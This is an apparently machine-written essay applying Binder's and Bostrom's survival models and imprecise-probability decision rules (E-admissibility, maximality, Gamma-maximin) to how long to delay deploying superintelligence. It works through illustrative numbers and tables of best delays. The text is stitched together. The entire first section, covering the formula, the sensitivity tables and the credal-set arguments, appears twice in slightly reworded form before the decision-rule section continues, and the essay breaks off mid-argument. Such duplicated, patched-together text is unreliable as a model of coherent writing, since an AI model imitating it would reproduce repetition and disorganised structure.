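# Imprecise probabilities and how long to delay a risky transition: when many delays are permitted

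## The timing problem and why one might use a set of probabilities

The timing problem for a risky transition is how long a society should wait before taking a dangerous one-off step, when preparation makes the step safer but waiting has dangers of its own. Most writers on the problem have in mind the deployment of superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Large-scale geoengineering raises the same problem. Deploying it badly could cause a catastrophe, but deploying it well would remove an existing danger, so each extra year of research is also an extra year of exposure to a changing climate.

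If the society knows the relevant probabilities exactly, there is usually one best delay, but it may well not know them. Some philosophers and statisticians hold that when the evidence is poor, a reasonable person's beliefs correspond to a set of probability functions. The best delay can differ greatly from one function in the set to another. Several well-known decision rules then permit a range of delays, and the society still has to choose one.

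### Two dangers, one formula

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers a rule of thumb for how delaying superintelligence affects total existential risk, the risk to humanity's survival or its whole future. Delay tends to lower the total if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the other existential risks, and to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively low. Delay can raise the total because superintelligence could reduce most of the other risks, including those from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, and postponing it prolongs exposure to them.

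That seems roughly right, but it leaves out speed. A transition with a 50% chance of disaster gives no reason to wait if the chance will still be 50% in a century. Damon Binder's model of 2021 puts the speed in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes it as a minimalist model that trades accumulated background risk against the one-off risk of superintelligence. It needs four quantities:

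- the background hazard, μ: the yearly rate of catastrophe from other causes for as long as the society has not made the transition;
- the initial transition risk, p0: the probability that the transition itself causes catastrophe if the society makes it now;
- the rate of safety progress, λ: the yearly proportional rate at which waiting reduces the transition risk;
- the delay, T: the number of years from now until the transition.

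With a constant hazard, the chance of getting through a wait of T years is exp(−μT). The transition risk at the end of the wait, p, has fallen to p0·exp(−λT). The society has to get through both, so its survival probability is the product

S(T) = exp(−μT) · (1 − p0·exp(−λT)).

The model treats every success as equally good and assumes that success permanently ends the background hazard. The only goal is therefore to maximize S.

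Consider a society that has already waited and is wondering about one more short stretch of time. The extra wait lowers the transition risk at the rate λp. It also exposes the society to the background hazard μ, which matters only in the cases where the transition would have gone well, a fraction 1 − p of them. Waiting therefore pays while λp is larger than μ(1 − p). Differentiating S gives the same thing: the slope is exp(−μT)·[(λ + μ)p − μ], which is zero when

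p = μ/(λ + μ).

This is the stopping condition. Bostrom words it as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, and "safety" there has to mean the chance of success, 1 − p, whose proportional growth is λp/(1 − p). It doesn't mean λ itself. Putting p0·exp(−λT) in place of p and solving for T gives the best delay,

T* = (1/λ) · ln[p0(λ + μ)/μ],

or zero if that comes out negative. The initial risk p0 does not appear in the stopping condition. Two societies that face the same hazard and make the same progress should launch at the same level of risk, however dangerous the transition looked to each of them at the start; the one with the worse start just has longer to wait.

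If λ = 0.1, μ = 0.001 and p0 = 0.2, the transition carries a 20% risk today, that risk falls by about a tenth each year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. The stopping risk is then 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, and the best delay is 10·ln(20.2), or about 30 years.

| Delay | Transition risk at launch | Chance of getting through the wait | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 80.0% |
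| 10 years | 7.4% | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| 20 years | 2.7% | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| 30 years | 1.0% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| 100 years | under 0.01% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

These inputs are illustrative. No published work seems to apply the decision rules for sets of probabilities to this problem, so the running example is a new calculation using Binder's formula. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) covers a similar subject, the pacing of AI when the productivity of safety work is uncertain, and cites both Binder and Bostrom.

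The formula makes some strong simplifications. It assumes one decision-maker controls the date, whereas Bostrom points out that nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives. It holds μ fixed, though he expects background existential risk to grow as other powerful technologies appear. It also assumes the transition risk falls smoothly, but *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists war and a hardware overhang (computing power that accumulates and then becomes available to new systems all at once) as things that could raise AI risk during the wait, and cognitive enhancement as something that could lower it.

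### How far the answer moves

Even if we accept the formula, the best delay of thirty years is sensitive to its inputs. With the other inputs fixed, lowering the background hazard from 0.001 to 0.0001 increases the best delay to 53 years, while raising it to 0.01 reduces the delay to 8 years. At 0.025 or above, the society should make the transition immediately.

The initial risk matters too, though less than one might expect, because it enters only through a logarithm. At 5% the wait is 16 years. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two rival states racing to build human-level AI, includes a "safety learning rate" much like λ and assumes that deployment with no safety research would almost guarantee failure. That corresponds to a p0 close to 1, and Binder's formula then gives 46 years. (The race model itself leaves the best time to deploy for future research.)

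As safety progress slows, the best delay first lengthens and then shortens. It rises from 14 years at λ = 0.3 to just under 80 years at λ = 0.012, then falls to 36 years at λ = 0.005 and to zero at 0.004 or below. When progress is fast, the safety work is soon done, and when it is very slow, waiting achieves almost nothing. So a society that learns its safety research is going worse than it hoped can't tell from this alone whether it should wait longer or stop waiting.

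Bostrom finds the same hump in a model that measures something else. Binder counts humanity's survival; Bostrom counts the expected remaining life-years of people who are already alive, a restriction philosophers call person-affecting. He supposes that people now face a yearly chance of death of 1 in 40, which gives them 40 more years on average, and that a successful launch would cut it to 1 in 1,400. A catastrophic launch kills everyone. These are some of the delays that maximise expected life-years in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the initial risk (across) and the yearly percentage by which safety work reduces it (down):

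| Safety progress per year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | now | now | now | now | never |
| 0.1% | now | now | now | now | 58.1 years |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

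Bostrom says that some of the inputs are perhaps unrealistically extreme and that he includes them to show the full space of possibilities. But the optimal launch date in his model also varies widely across less extreme inputs. At a 50% initial risk, it is optimal to launch today if progress is 1% a year and to wait more than nine years if it is 10%, and it's hard to think of current evidence that would firmly exclude either rate.

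Bostrom's cell for 20% risk and 10% progress is nearly the running example, and it gives a delay of eight months. Binder's formula, with the rate of progress matched exactly and μ = 0.001, gives 29 years. Almost all of the difference comes from the hazard. In Bostrom's model ordinary mortality, at 2.5% a year, counts against waiting, whereas in Binder's model only a catastrophe for humanity counts, because people who die of old age have successors. The algebra is otherwise very similar. Bostrom's stopping risk is (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), where m0 and m1 are the yearly mortality rates before and after launch and r is the continuous rate of safety progress; m1 is subtracted because life-years before the launch also have some value. With 10% progress a year, the stopping risk is about 19% in Bostrom's model and 1% under Binder's formula.

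The best delay in these models depends partly on value judgements, such as the discount rate and whether to count present lives or humanity's survival. When Bostrom discounts future life-years at 3% a year, the best delay for a 50% risk and 1% progress goes from zero to 29.1 years. A set of probabilities is instead a way to represent doubt about facts, namely the hazard, the progress and the initial risk.

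### One spread of probabilities, or a set of them

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If getting through both the wait and the transition has value 1 and catastrophe has value 0, the expected value of a delay is its survival probability.

A precise probability is a single probability function, which assigns one number to every proposition the decision-maker has a view about. The alternative is a credal set, the set of probability functions the decision-maker has not ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests picturing this set as a committee that represents one person's beliefs, with each member holding one precise opinion. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives a statistician's version, in which the set is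 also closed and convex. Convexity means that if the set contains two functions, it also contains every weighted average of them.

A credal set is different from ordinary uncertainty about the inputs. Suppose that λ is either 0.01 or 0.1, with the other inputs as before. The best delay is about 79 years if λ is 0.01 and about 30 if it is 0.1. Someone who gives the two values even odds is very uncertain about λ but still has a precise probability. They can average the survival probability over both cases, and the average is highest at a delay of 37 years. The best delay would be 69 years with odds of nine to one in favour of slow progress, and 31 years with the same odds in favour of fast progress. Someone with a credal set has not settled on any of these odds, so they have no single average to maximise.

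One might decline to settle on single values for p0, λ and μ mainly because the evidence for them is weak. Nobody has a track record from which to estimate p0, since the society makes the transition only once. Researchers can count the safety problems they have solved, but λ is the rate of decline in the probability of an event that has never happened, and it isn't clear what would count as measuring it. The long history of human survival provides some evidence about μ, but little about technologies that have existed for only a few years or don't exist yet.

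A precise probability can't adequately represent how thin this evidence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes the balance of evidence (the direction it points in) from its weight (how much of it there is). A person may give heads a probability of one half both before the first toss of an unfamiliar coin and after a thousand tosses that split evenly, even though they have far more evidence in the second case. Evidence can also be unspecific. If we know only that a coin's bias towards heads lies between 2/3 and 1, that information is definite, but it doesn't support any particular number in that range.

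Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended sets of probabilities from the 1970s onwards, thought that refusing to name a number could be the rational response to such evidence. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he stresses that the refusal may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" about what the evidence supports, rather than from confusion about one's own state of mind. Mark Kaplan objected more sharply to the demand for a determinate probability for every hypothesis. He thought it was wrong even if people can meet it, because anyone who did would be "not giving evidence its due". In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder states the corresponding positive proposal, that the set should include every probability function compatible with the evidence.

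The practical worry about using a single probability is that the choice of it may be arbitrary. Troffaes illustrates this with a coin whose probability of heads is known only to lie between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a mixed bet pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The bet on tails has the highest expected value if the probability of heads is below 40%, the mixed bet if it is between 40% and two-thirds, and the bet on heads if it is above two-thirds. Someone who insists on a single probability has to choose it without grounds, and that choice determines which bet they take. The timing problem is worse in this respect, since an arbitrary choice of λ can move the date by half a century.

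Spreading the probability evenly over the candidates, so as to favour none of them, gives different results depending on how one describes the candidates. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, holds that rationality requires beliefs not to vary with irrelevant differences in presentation, and finds that precise probabilities do badly by this requirement. One of the cases is Bas van Fraassen's box factory, which makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. An even spread over side lengths gives a one-half chance that the next cube's side is under half a metre, while an even spread over volumes gives one-eighth.

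The same thing happens with the rate of safety progress, λ. Suppose we know only that λ lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so that the transition risk halves every 7 to 69 years. With μ and p0 as in the running example, the best delay is about 44 years under a uniform distribution over λ and about 63 years under a uniform distribution over the halving time. Both distributions express the same ignorance, and nothing in the problem favours one over the other. A credal set can contain both, so we need not choose between them.

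People's actual choices lend some further support, though I'd be wary of a "should" built on them alone.

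## The timing problem and why one might use a set of probabilities

The timing problem for a risky transition is how long a society should wait before taking a dangerous one-off step, when preparation makes the step safer but waiting has dangers of its own. Most writers on the problem have in mind the deployment of superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Large-scale geoengineering poses the same problem. A botched deployment could be a catastrophe, but each extra year of research prolongs exposure to the danger from climate change that a successful deployment would remove.

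If the society knows the relevant probabilities exactly, there is usually one best delay, but it may well not know them. Some philosophers and statisticians hold that when evidence is poor, a reasonable person's beliefs correspond to a set of probability functions. Different functions in the set can favour very different delays. When they do, several well-known decision rules permit a range of delays, and the society still has to pick a date.

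### Two dangers, one formula

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a rule of thumb for how delaying superintelligence affects total existential risk, meaning the risk of events that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. Superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, including those from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, so delaying it prolongs exposure to them. Delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the others, and to raise the total if the risk from AI is comparatively low.

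That seems roughly right, but it leaves out speed. A transition with a 50% chance of disaster gives no reason to wait if the chance will still be 50% in a century. Damon Binder's model of 2021 puts the speed in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes it as a minimalist model that trades accumulated background risk against the one-off risk of superintelligence. It needs four quantities:

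- the background hazard, μ: the yearly rate of catastrophe from other causes for as long as the society has not made the transition;
- the initial transition risk, p0: the probability that the transition itself causes catastrophe if the society makes it now;
- the rate of safety progress, λ: the yearly proportional rate at which waiting reduces the transition risk;
- the delay, T: the number of years from now until the transition.

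With a constant hazard, the chance of getting through a wait of T years is exp(−μT). The transition risk at the end of the wait, p, has fallen to p0·exp(−λT). The society has to get through both, so its survival probability is the product

S(T) = exp(−μT) · (1 − p0·exp(−λT)).

In the model, every success is equally good and permanently ends the background hazard, so the only goal is to maximize S.

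Consider a society that has already waited and is wondering about one more short stretch of time. The extra wait lowers the transition risk at the rate λp. It also exposes the society to the background hazard μ, which matters only in the cases where the transition would have gone well, a fraction 1 − p of them. Waiting therefore pays while λp is larger than μ(1 − p). Differentiating S gives the same result: the slope is exp(−μT)·[(λ + μ)p − μ], which is zero when

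p = μ/(λ + μ).

This is the stopping condition. Bostrom words it as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, and "safety" there has to mean the chance of success, 1 − p, whose proportional growth is λp/(1 − p). It doesn't mean λ itself. Putting p0·exp(−λT) in place of p and solving for T gives the best delay,

T* = (1/λ) · ln[p0(λ + μ)/μ],

or zero if that comes out negative. The initial risk p0 does not appear in the stopping condition. Two societies that face the same hazard and make the same progress should launch at the same level of risk, however dangerous the transition looked to each of them at the start, unless the risk is already below that level. The one with the worse start just has longer to wait.

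If a transition carries a 20% risk today (p0 = 0.2), that risk falls by about 10% a year (λ = 0.1), and the background hazard is one in a thousand a year (μ = 0.001), then the stopping risk is 0.001/0.101, or roughly 1%. The best delay is 10·ln(20.2), or about 30 years.

| Delay | Transition risk at launch | Chance of getting through the wait | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 80.0% |
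| 10 years | 7.4% | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| 20 years | 2.7% | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| 30 years | 1.0% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| 100 years | under 0.01% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

These inputs are illustrative. No published work seems to apply the decision rules for sets of probabilities to this problem, so the running example is a new calculation using Binder's formula. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) covers a related subject, the pacing of AI when the productivity of safety work is uncertain, and cites both Binder and Bostrom.

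The formula makes some strong simplifications. It gives one decision-maker control of the date, whereas Bostrom points out that nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives. It holds μ fixed, though he expects background existential risk to grow as other powerful technologies appear. It also has the transition risk falling smoothly, but *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* names war and a hardware overhang (computing power that accumulates and then becomes available to new systems all at once) as things that could raise AI risk, and cognitive enhancement as something that could lower it.

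### How far the answer moves

Even if one accepts the formula, the thirty-year delay is sensitive to the background hazard. With the other inputs fixed, lowering the hazard from 0.001 to 0.0001 lengthens the best delay to 53 years. Raising it to 0.01 shortens the delay to 8 years, and at 0.025 or above, the society should make the transition immediately.

The initial risk matters too, though less than one might expect, because it enters only through a logarithm. At 5% the wait is 16 years. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two rival states racing to build human-level AI, includes a "safety learning rate" much like λ and assumes that deployment with no safety research would almost guarantee failure. That corresponds to a p0 close to 1, and Binder's formula then gives 46 years. (The race model itself leaves the best time to deploy for future research.)

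The rate of safety progress, λ, has the oddest effect on the best delay. At λ = 0.3 the best delay is 14 years. As progress slows, it lengthens to just under 80 years at λ = 0.012, then shortens to 36 years at λ = 0.005, and is zero at 0.004 or below. When progress is fast, the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, waiting achieves almost nothing. So a society that learns its safety research is going more slowly than it hoped can't tell from this alone whether to wait longer or stop waiting.

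Bostrom finds the same hump in a model that measures something else. Binder counts humanity's survival; Bostrom counts the expected remaining life-years of people who are already alive, a restriction philosophers call person-affecting. He supposes that people now face a yearly chance of death of 1 in 40, which gives them 40 more years on average, and that a successful launch would cut it to 1 in 1,400. A catastrophic launch kills everyone. These are some of the delays that maximise expected life-years in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the initial risk (across) and the yearly percentage by which safety work reduces it (down):

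| Safety progress per year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | now | now | now | now | never |
| 0.1% | now | now | now | now | 58.1 years |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

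Bostrom says that some of the inputs are perhaps unrealistically extreme and that he includes them to show the full space of possibilities. But the best launch date varies widely even among less extreme inputs. At a 50% initial risk, it is best to launch today if progress is 1% a year and to wait more than nine years if it is 10%. It's hard to think of evidence available now that would firmly exclude either rate.

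Bostrom's cell for 20% risk and 10% progress is nearly the running example, and it gives a delay of eight months. Binder's formula, with the rate of progress matched exactly and μ = 0.001, gives 29 years. Almost all of the difference comes from the hazard. Bostrom's model counts ordinary mortality, at 2.5% a year, as a reason not to wait, whereas in Binder's model people who die of old age have successors and only a catastrophe for humanity counts. The algebra is otherwise very similar. Bostrom's stopping risk is (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), where m0 and m1 are the yearly mortality rates before and after launch and r is the continuous rate of safety progress. The formula subtracts m1 because life-years before the launch also have some value. With 10% progress a year, Bostrom's stopping risk is about 19% and Binder's is 1%.

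The best delay in these models depends partly on what one values. When Bostrom discounts future life-years at 3% a year, for example, the best delay for a 50% risk and 1% progress rises from zero to 29.1 years. The choice between counting present lives and counting humanity's survival is also a matter of values. A set of probabilities instead represents uncertainty about facts, namely the hazard, the progress and the initial risk.

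### One spread of probabilities, or a set of them

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If getting through both the wait and the transition counts as 1 and catastrophe as 0, the expected value of a delay is its survival probability.

A precise probability is a single probability function, which assigns one number to every proposition the decision-maker has a view about. The alternative is a credal set, the set of probability functions that the decision-maker has not ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests picturing this set as a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion and together represent one person's beliefs. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, also requires the set to be closed and convex,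 where convex means that it contains every weighted average of any two functions in it.

A credal set is different from ordinary uncertainty about the inputs. Suppose that λ is either 0.01 or 0.1, with the other inputs as before. The best delay is about 79 years if λ is 0.01 and about 30 if it is 0.1. Someone who gives the two values even odds is very uncertain about λ but still has a precise probability. They can average the survival probability over both cases, and the average is highest at a delay of 37 years. The best delay would be 69 years with odds of nine to one in favour of slow progress (λ = 0.01), and 31 years with nine to one in favour of fast progress (λ = 0.1). Someone with a credal set has not settled on any of these odds, so they have no single average to maximise.

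The main reason not to settle on single values for p0, λ and μ is that the evidence about them is poor. The society makes the transition only once, so there is no track record from which to estimate p0. Researchers can count the safety problems they have solved, but λ is the rate of decline in the probability of an event that has never happened, and it isn't clear what would count as measuring it. The long history of human survival is some evidence about μ, but we can learn little from it about technologies that have existed for only a few years or don't exist yet.

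A precise probability cannot adequately represent how thin this evidence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes the balance of evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much of it there is). A person may give heads a probability of one half both before the first toss of an unfamiliar coin and after a thousand tosses that split evenly, despite having much more evidence after the tosses. Evidence can also be unspecific. If we know only that a coin's bias towards heads lies between 2/3 and 1, that information is definite, but it doesn't support any particular number in that range.

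Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended sets of probabilities from the 1970s onwards, thought that refusing to name a number could be the rational response to such evidence. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes, he stresses that the refusal may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" about what the evidence supports, rather than from confusion about one's own state of mind. Mark Kaplan put the complaint more sharply, objecting that anyone who met the demand for a determinate probability for every hypothesis would be "not giving evidence its due", however easy they found it. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, states the corresponding positive proposal that the set should include every probability function compatible with the evidence.

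The practical worry is that the choice of a single probability would be arbitrary. Troffaes illustrates this with a coin whose probability of heads is known only to lie between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a mixed bet pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The bet on tails has the highest expected value if the probability of heads is below 40%, the mixed bet if it is between 40% and two-thirds, and the bet on heads if it is above two-thirds. Someone who insists on a single probability has to pick it without grounds, and their choice of bet depends on that pick. In the timing problem, an equally groundless choice of λ can move the date by half a century.

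Spreading the probability evenly over the candidates is a natural way to favour none of them, and Bostrom does this with seven levels of initial risk in a later variant of his model, but what counts as "evenly" depends on how one describes the candidates. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, holds that rational beliefs should not vary with irrelevant differences in presentation, and finds orthodox precise probabilities inadequate. One of his cases is van Fraassen's box factory. If the factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, spreading the probability evenly over side lengths gives a one-half chance that the next cube's side is under half a metre, while spreading it evenly over volumes gives one-eighth.

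The same thing happens with safety progress. Suppose λ is between 0.01 and 0.1, so the transition risk halves every 7 to 69 years. With μ and p0 as in the running example, the best delay is about 44 years under a uniform distribution over λ and about 63 years under a uniform distribution over the halving time. Both distributions express the same ignorance, and nothing in the problem favours one over the other, but a credal set can contain both.

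Some people's choices also fit no single probability function. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds ninety marbles, thirty red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference makes sense only if red is more probable than blue. But "not red" means blue or yellow, and "not blue" means red or yellow, so the second makes sense only if blue is more probable than red. No probability function allows both preferences, but a credal set can give red exactly one-third and blue anything from zero to two-thirds, and a dislike of unknown odds then explains both.

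How much this proves is debatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a rival explanation from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that people suspect whoever offers the bet has some advantage over them. It also cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than researchers usually suppose. Even if the pattern is common, it may just be a mistake. The case for using a set of probabilities therefore has to rest mainly on the argument from thin evidence.

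Defenders of precision have an answer to that argument too. They grant that nobody has a sharp probability for everything, but they attribute this to limited computing power and limited insight into one's own mind, and hold that an ideal reasoner would have the numbers. Defenders of credal sets think that even an ideal reasoner would lack them when the evidence is poor. If the defenders of precision are right, a society with a wide set of probabilities for λ has more thinking to do, which would lead to a best date if completed. Otherwise, the society could reason perfectly about all its evidence and still have no best date.

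Vallinder discusses a known problem with very broad sets, called belief inertia, in which an imprecise believer fails to learn from evidence that ought to be informative. If a society includes some functions that initially assign nearly all their probability to slow safety progress, and others that assign nearly all of it to fast progress, twenty years of data may leave some functions at each extreme and the set about as wide as before. Bradley argues that a large class of credal sets escapes the problem. Even so, a society that wants to learn while it waits has to exclude some functions at the start, and a range such as 0.01 to 0.1 for λ is already a claim about the world that somebody would have to defend.

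## Which delays each decision rule permits

The decision rules for sets of probabilities compare options by their expected value under each probability function in the set. In the timing problem, each combination of values for μ, λ and p0 is a state of the world. The expected value of a delay T under a given function is the average of the survival probability S(T) across these states, weighted by the probability the function assigns to each state.

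This assumes that the choice of delay does not affect which state is true. Troffaes makes the same assumption in his survey of the rules and calls it act-state independence. The assumption would fail if, for instance, deciding to wait fifty years led safety researchers to work more slowly.

### Three rules

Write C for the credal set and E_P(T) for the expected value of delay T on the function P.

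- T is E-admissible if C contains a function P such that E_P(T) ≥ E_P(T′) for every other delay T′.
- T is maximal if, for every other delay T′, C contains a function P such that E_P(T) ≥ E_P(T′).
- Gamma-maximin picks the delay for which the lowest value of E_P(T), over all the functions P in C, is highest.

E-admissibility requires a single function on which T does at least as well as every rival, whereas maximality allows a different function for each rival. Every E-admissible delay is therefore maximal, but a maximal delay need not be E-admissible. Troffaes proves that Gamma-maximin always picks a maximal option. That option need not be E-admissible either.

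E-admissibility (the E stands for expectation) is Levi's rule, which he treats as a first test that other tests may follow. The statistician Peter Walley is the main advocate of maximality. Gamma-maximin chooses the option with the highest minimum expected utility over the credal set, which is often called Gamma.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues explained in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003) that the three rules have much in common. Each rejects an option if some other option has a higher expected value on every function in a closed set. If the set contains only one function, each rule simply maximises expected value. None of them exposes its user to a Dutch book, a combination of bets that each look favourable on their own but together lose money whatever happens. This standard test of consistency therefore gives no reason to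 prefer one rule to another.

### Case 1: only the hazard is uncertain

In the running example, p0 = 0.2 and λ = 0.1. If the society knows only that the background hazard μ is between 0.001 and 0.01, its credal set contains every distribution over that interval. The table gives the survival probability for several delays when μ is 0.001, 0.003 or 0.01.

| Delay | μ = 0.001 | μ = 0.003 | μ = 0.01 |
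|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 7.9 years | 90.2% | 88.8% | 84.0% |
| 14 years | 93.7% | 91.2% | 82.6% |
| 20 years | 95.4% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
| 30.1 years | 96.1% | 90.5% | 73.3% |
| 50 years | 95.0% | 86.0% | 60.6% |

The best delay is 7.9 years if μ is 0.01 and 30.1 years if μ is 0.001. It changes continuously with μ, so every delay from 7.9 to 30.1 years is best for some hazard in the interval and is therefore E-admissible.

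No delay outside the range from 7.9 to 30.1 years is even maximal. For a fixed hazard, S(T) rises to a single peak and then falls. Beyond 30.1 years it falls for every hazard in the interval, so a delay of 30.1 years beats any longer delay, such as 50 years. Before 7.9 years it rises for every hazard, so a delay of 7.9 years beats any shorter one. Because these comparisons hold for every hazard, they also hold after averaging over hazards. E-admissibility and maximality therefore permit the same range of delays here.

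Gamma-maximin permits only one delay, 7.9 years. For any positive delay, a higher hazard lowers the chance of surviving the wait and doesn't affect the transition risk, so S(T) falls as μ rises. Every delay therefore has its lowest expected value at μ = 0.01, the top of the interval. (With no delay, survival is 80% at every hazard.) Applying the rule is thus the same as maximising survival on the assumption that the hazard is 0.01.

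E-admissibility and maximality compare delays under the same probability function, which lets them reject some delays that a cruder rule permits. Troffaes also describes this cruder rule, interval dominance, which rejects an option only if its highest expected value is below some other option's lowest. In case 1, a delay of 7.9 years has the highest minimum expected value, 84.0%. A delay of 100 years gives 90.5% if the hazard is 0.001, so interval dominance can't reject it, even though a delay of 30.1 years is better for every hazard in the interval. Interval dominance permits every delay from about 2.4 to 174 years.

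### Case 2: all three inputs are uncertain

Case 2 widens the doubt. The hazard μ is again between 0.001 and 0.01, but now λ may be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.2, and p0 anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. These are the best delays when each input is at one end of its interval:

| Hazard and safety progress | p0 = 0.1 | p0 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.001, λ = 0.02 | 37.1 years | 117.6 years |
| μ = 0.001, λ = 0.2 | 15.0 years | 23.1 years |
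| μ = 0.01, λ = 0.02 | now | 20.3 years |
| μ = 0.01, λ = 0.2 | 3.7 years | 11.8 years |

Here too the best delay varies continuously with the inputs, so every delay from zero to about 118 years is E-admissible. Any longer delay fails both E-admissibility and maximality, because a delay of 117.6 years does better on every function in the set. Delays near the top of this range are best only when the transition is dangerous, safety progress is slow and other risks are low. The other seven combinations in the table all give best delays of less than forty years.

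Gamma-maximin picks a delay of 20.3 years. Survival falls as the hazard μ or the initial risk p0 rises and as safety progress λ falls, so the worst combination at every positive delay is μ = 0.01, p0 = 0.5 and λ = 0.02. A delay of 20.3 years is best for that combination and gives a survival probability of 54.4%, compared with 50% for launching at once. The rule would pick the same delay even if every other function in the set gave a much higher survival probability at some other date.

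Gamma-maximin is a pessimistic rule, and it can select a shorter or longer delay than an optimistic one. Gamma-maximax, its optimistic counterpart in Troffaes's survey, selects the option whose highest expected value is highest. In case 1, Gamma-maximax selects a delay of 30.1 years, 22 years longer than Gamma-maximin. In case 2, it selects a delay of 15 years, five years shorter than Gamma-maximin, because its best case includes a safer transition and fast safety progress.

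The society in case 1 knows more than the society in case 2, and its credal set is a subset of the other's. E-admissibility and maximality permit delays of 0–118 years in case 2 but only 7.9–30.1 years in case 1. Troffaes counts this narrowing as an advantage of the two rules, since a decision-maker with more definite beliefs should have fewer options left. Gamma-maximin permits a single delay in each case, 20.3 years in case 2 and 7.9 years in case 1.

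### When Gamma-maximin leaves more than one date

Gamma-maximin normally doesn't leave a wide range of dates, even when the set of probabilities is wide. It ranks the options by a single number, each option's lowest expected value. Several dates can remain only if they tie for first place.

Ties are hard to produce in the timing model. If p0 and λ are above zero throughout the set, and each input has a definite lowest and highest value, the logarithm of S(T) is a strictly concave function of T in every state. The lowest of several such curves is also strictly concave, so it has at most one highest point. More doubt about the inputs can move that point a long way, but it can't create a tie for the highest point.

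The exception is a set that includes a state in which catastrophe is certain at every date. Suppose the interval for p0 extends up to 1 and the interval for λ down to 0. In the worst state, the transition is then sure to fail whenever it happens, so the lowest survival probability is zero for every delay, and all delays tie. Raising the slowest possible progress from 0 to just 0.001 a year breaks the tie. With μ at most 0.01, Gamma-maximin then picks one date again, about 95 years from now, which guarantees a survival probability of 3.5%.

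Complete ignorance produces the same tie. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, note that if the set contains every probability function, Gamma-maximin becomes Wald's maximin principle, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome. The worst outcome of every launch date is the same catastrophe, so all the dates rank equally. Troffaes observes that the rule usually selects one option even under complete ignorance, but that applies when the options have different worst outcomes.

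A function on which catastrophe is certain also affects the other two rules. It gives every delay a value of zero, so all delays tie for best, and even a delay of ten thousand years is E-admissible by the definition above. Troffaes avoids this by first discarding any option if some other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. This rules out the ten-thousand-year delay, because a shorter wait is better in every state where survival is possible.

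### What happens if the set has no mixtures

Suppose the society in case 1 consults two experts. One puts the hazard at 0.001 and the other at 0.01, and the society's credal set contains only those two opinions. Only two delays are now E-admissible, 7.9 years and 30.1 years, because exactly one delay is best according to each expert.

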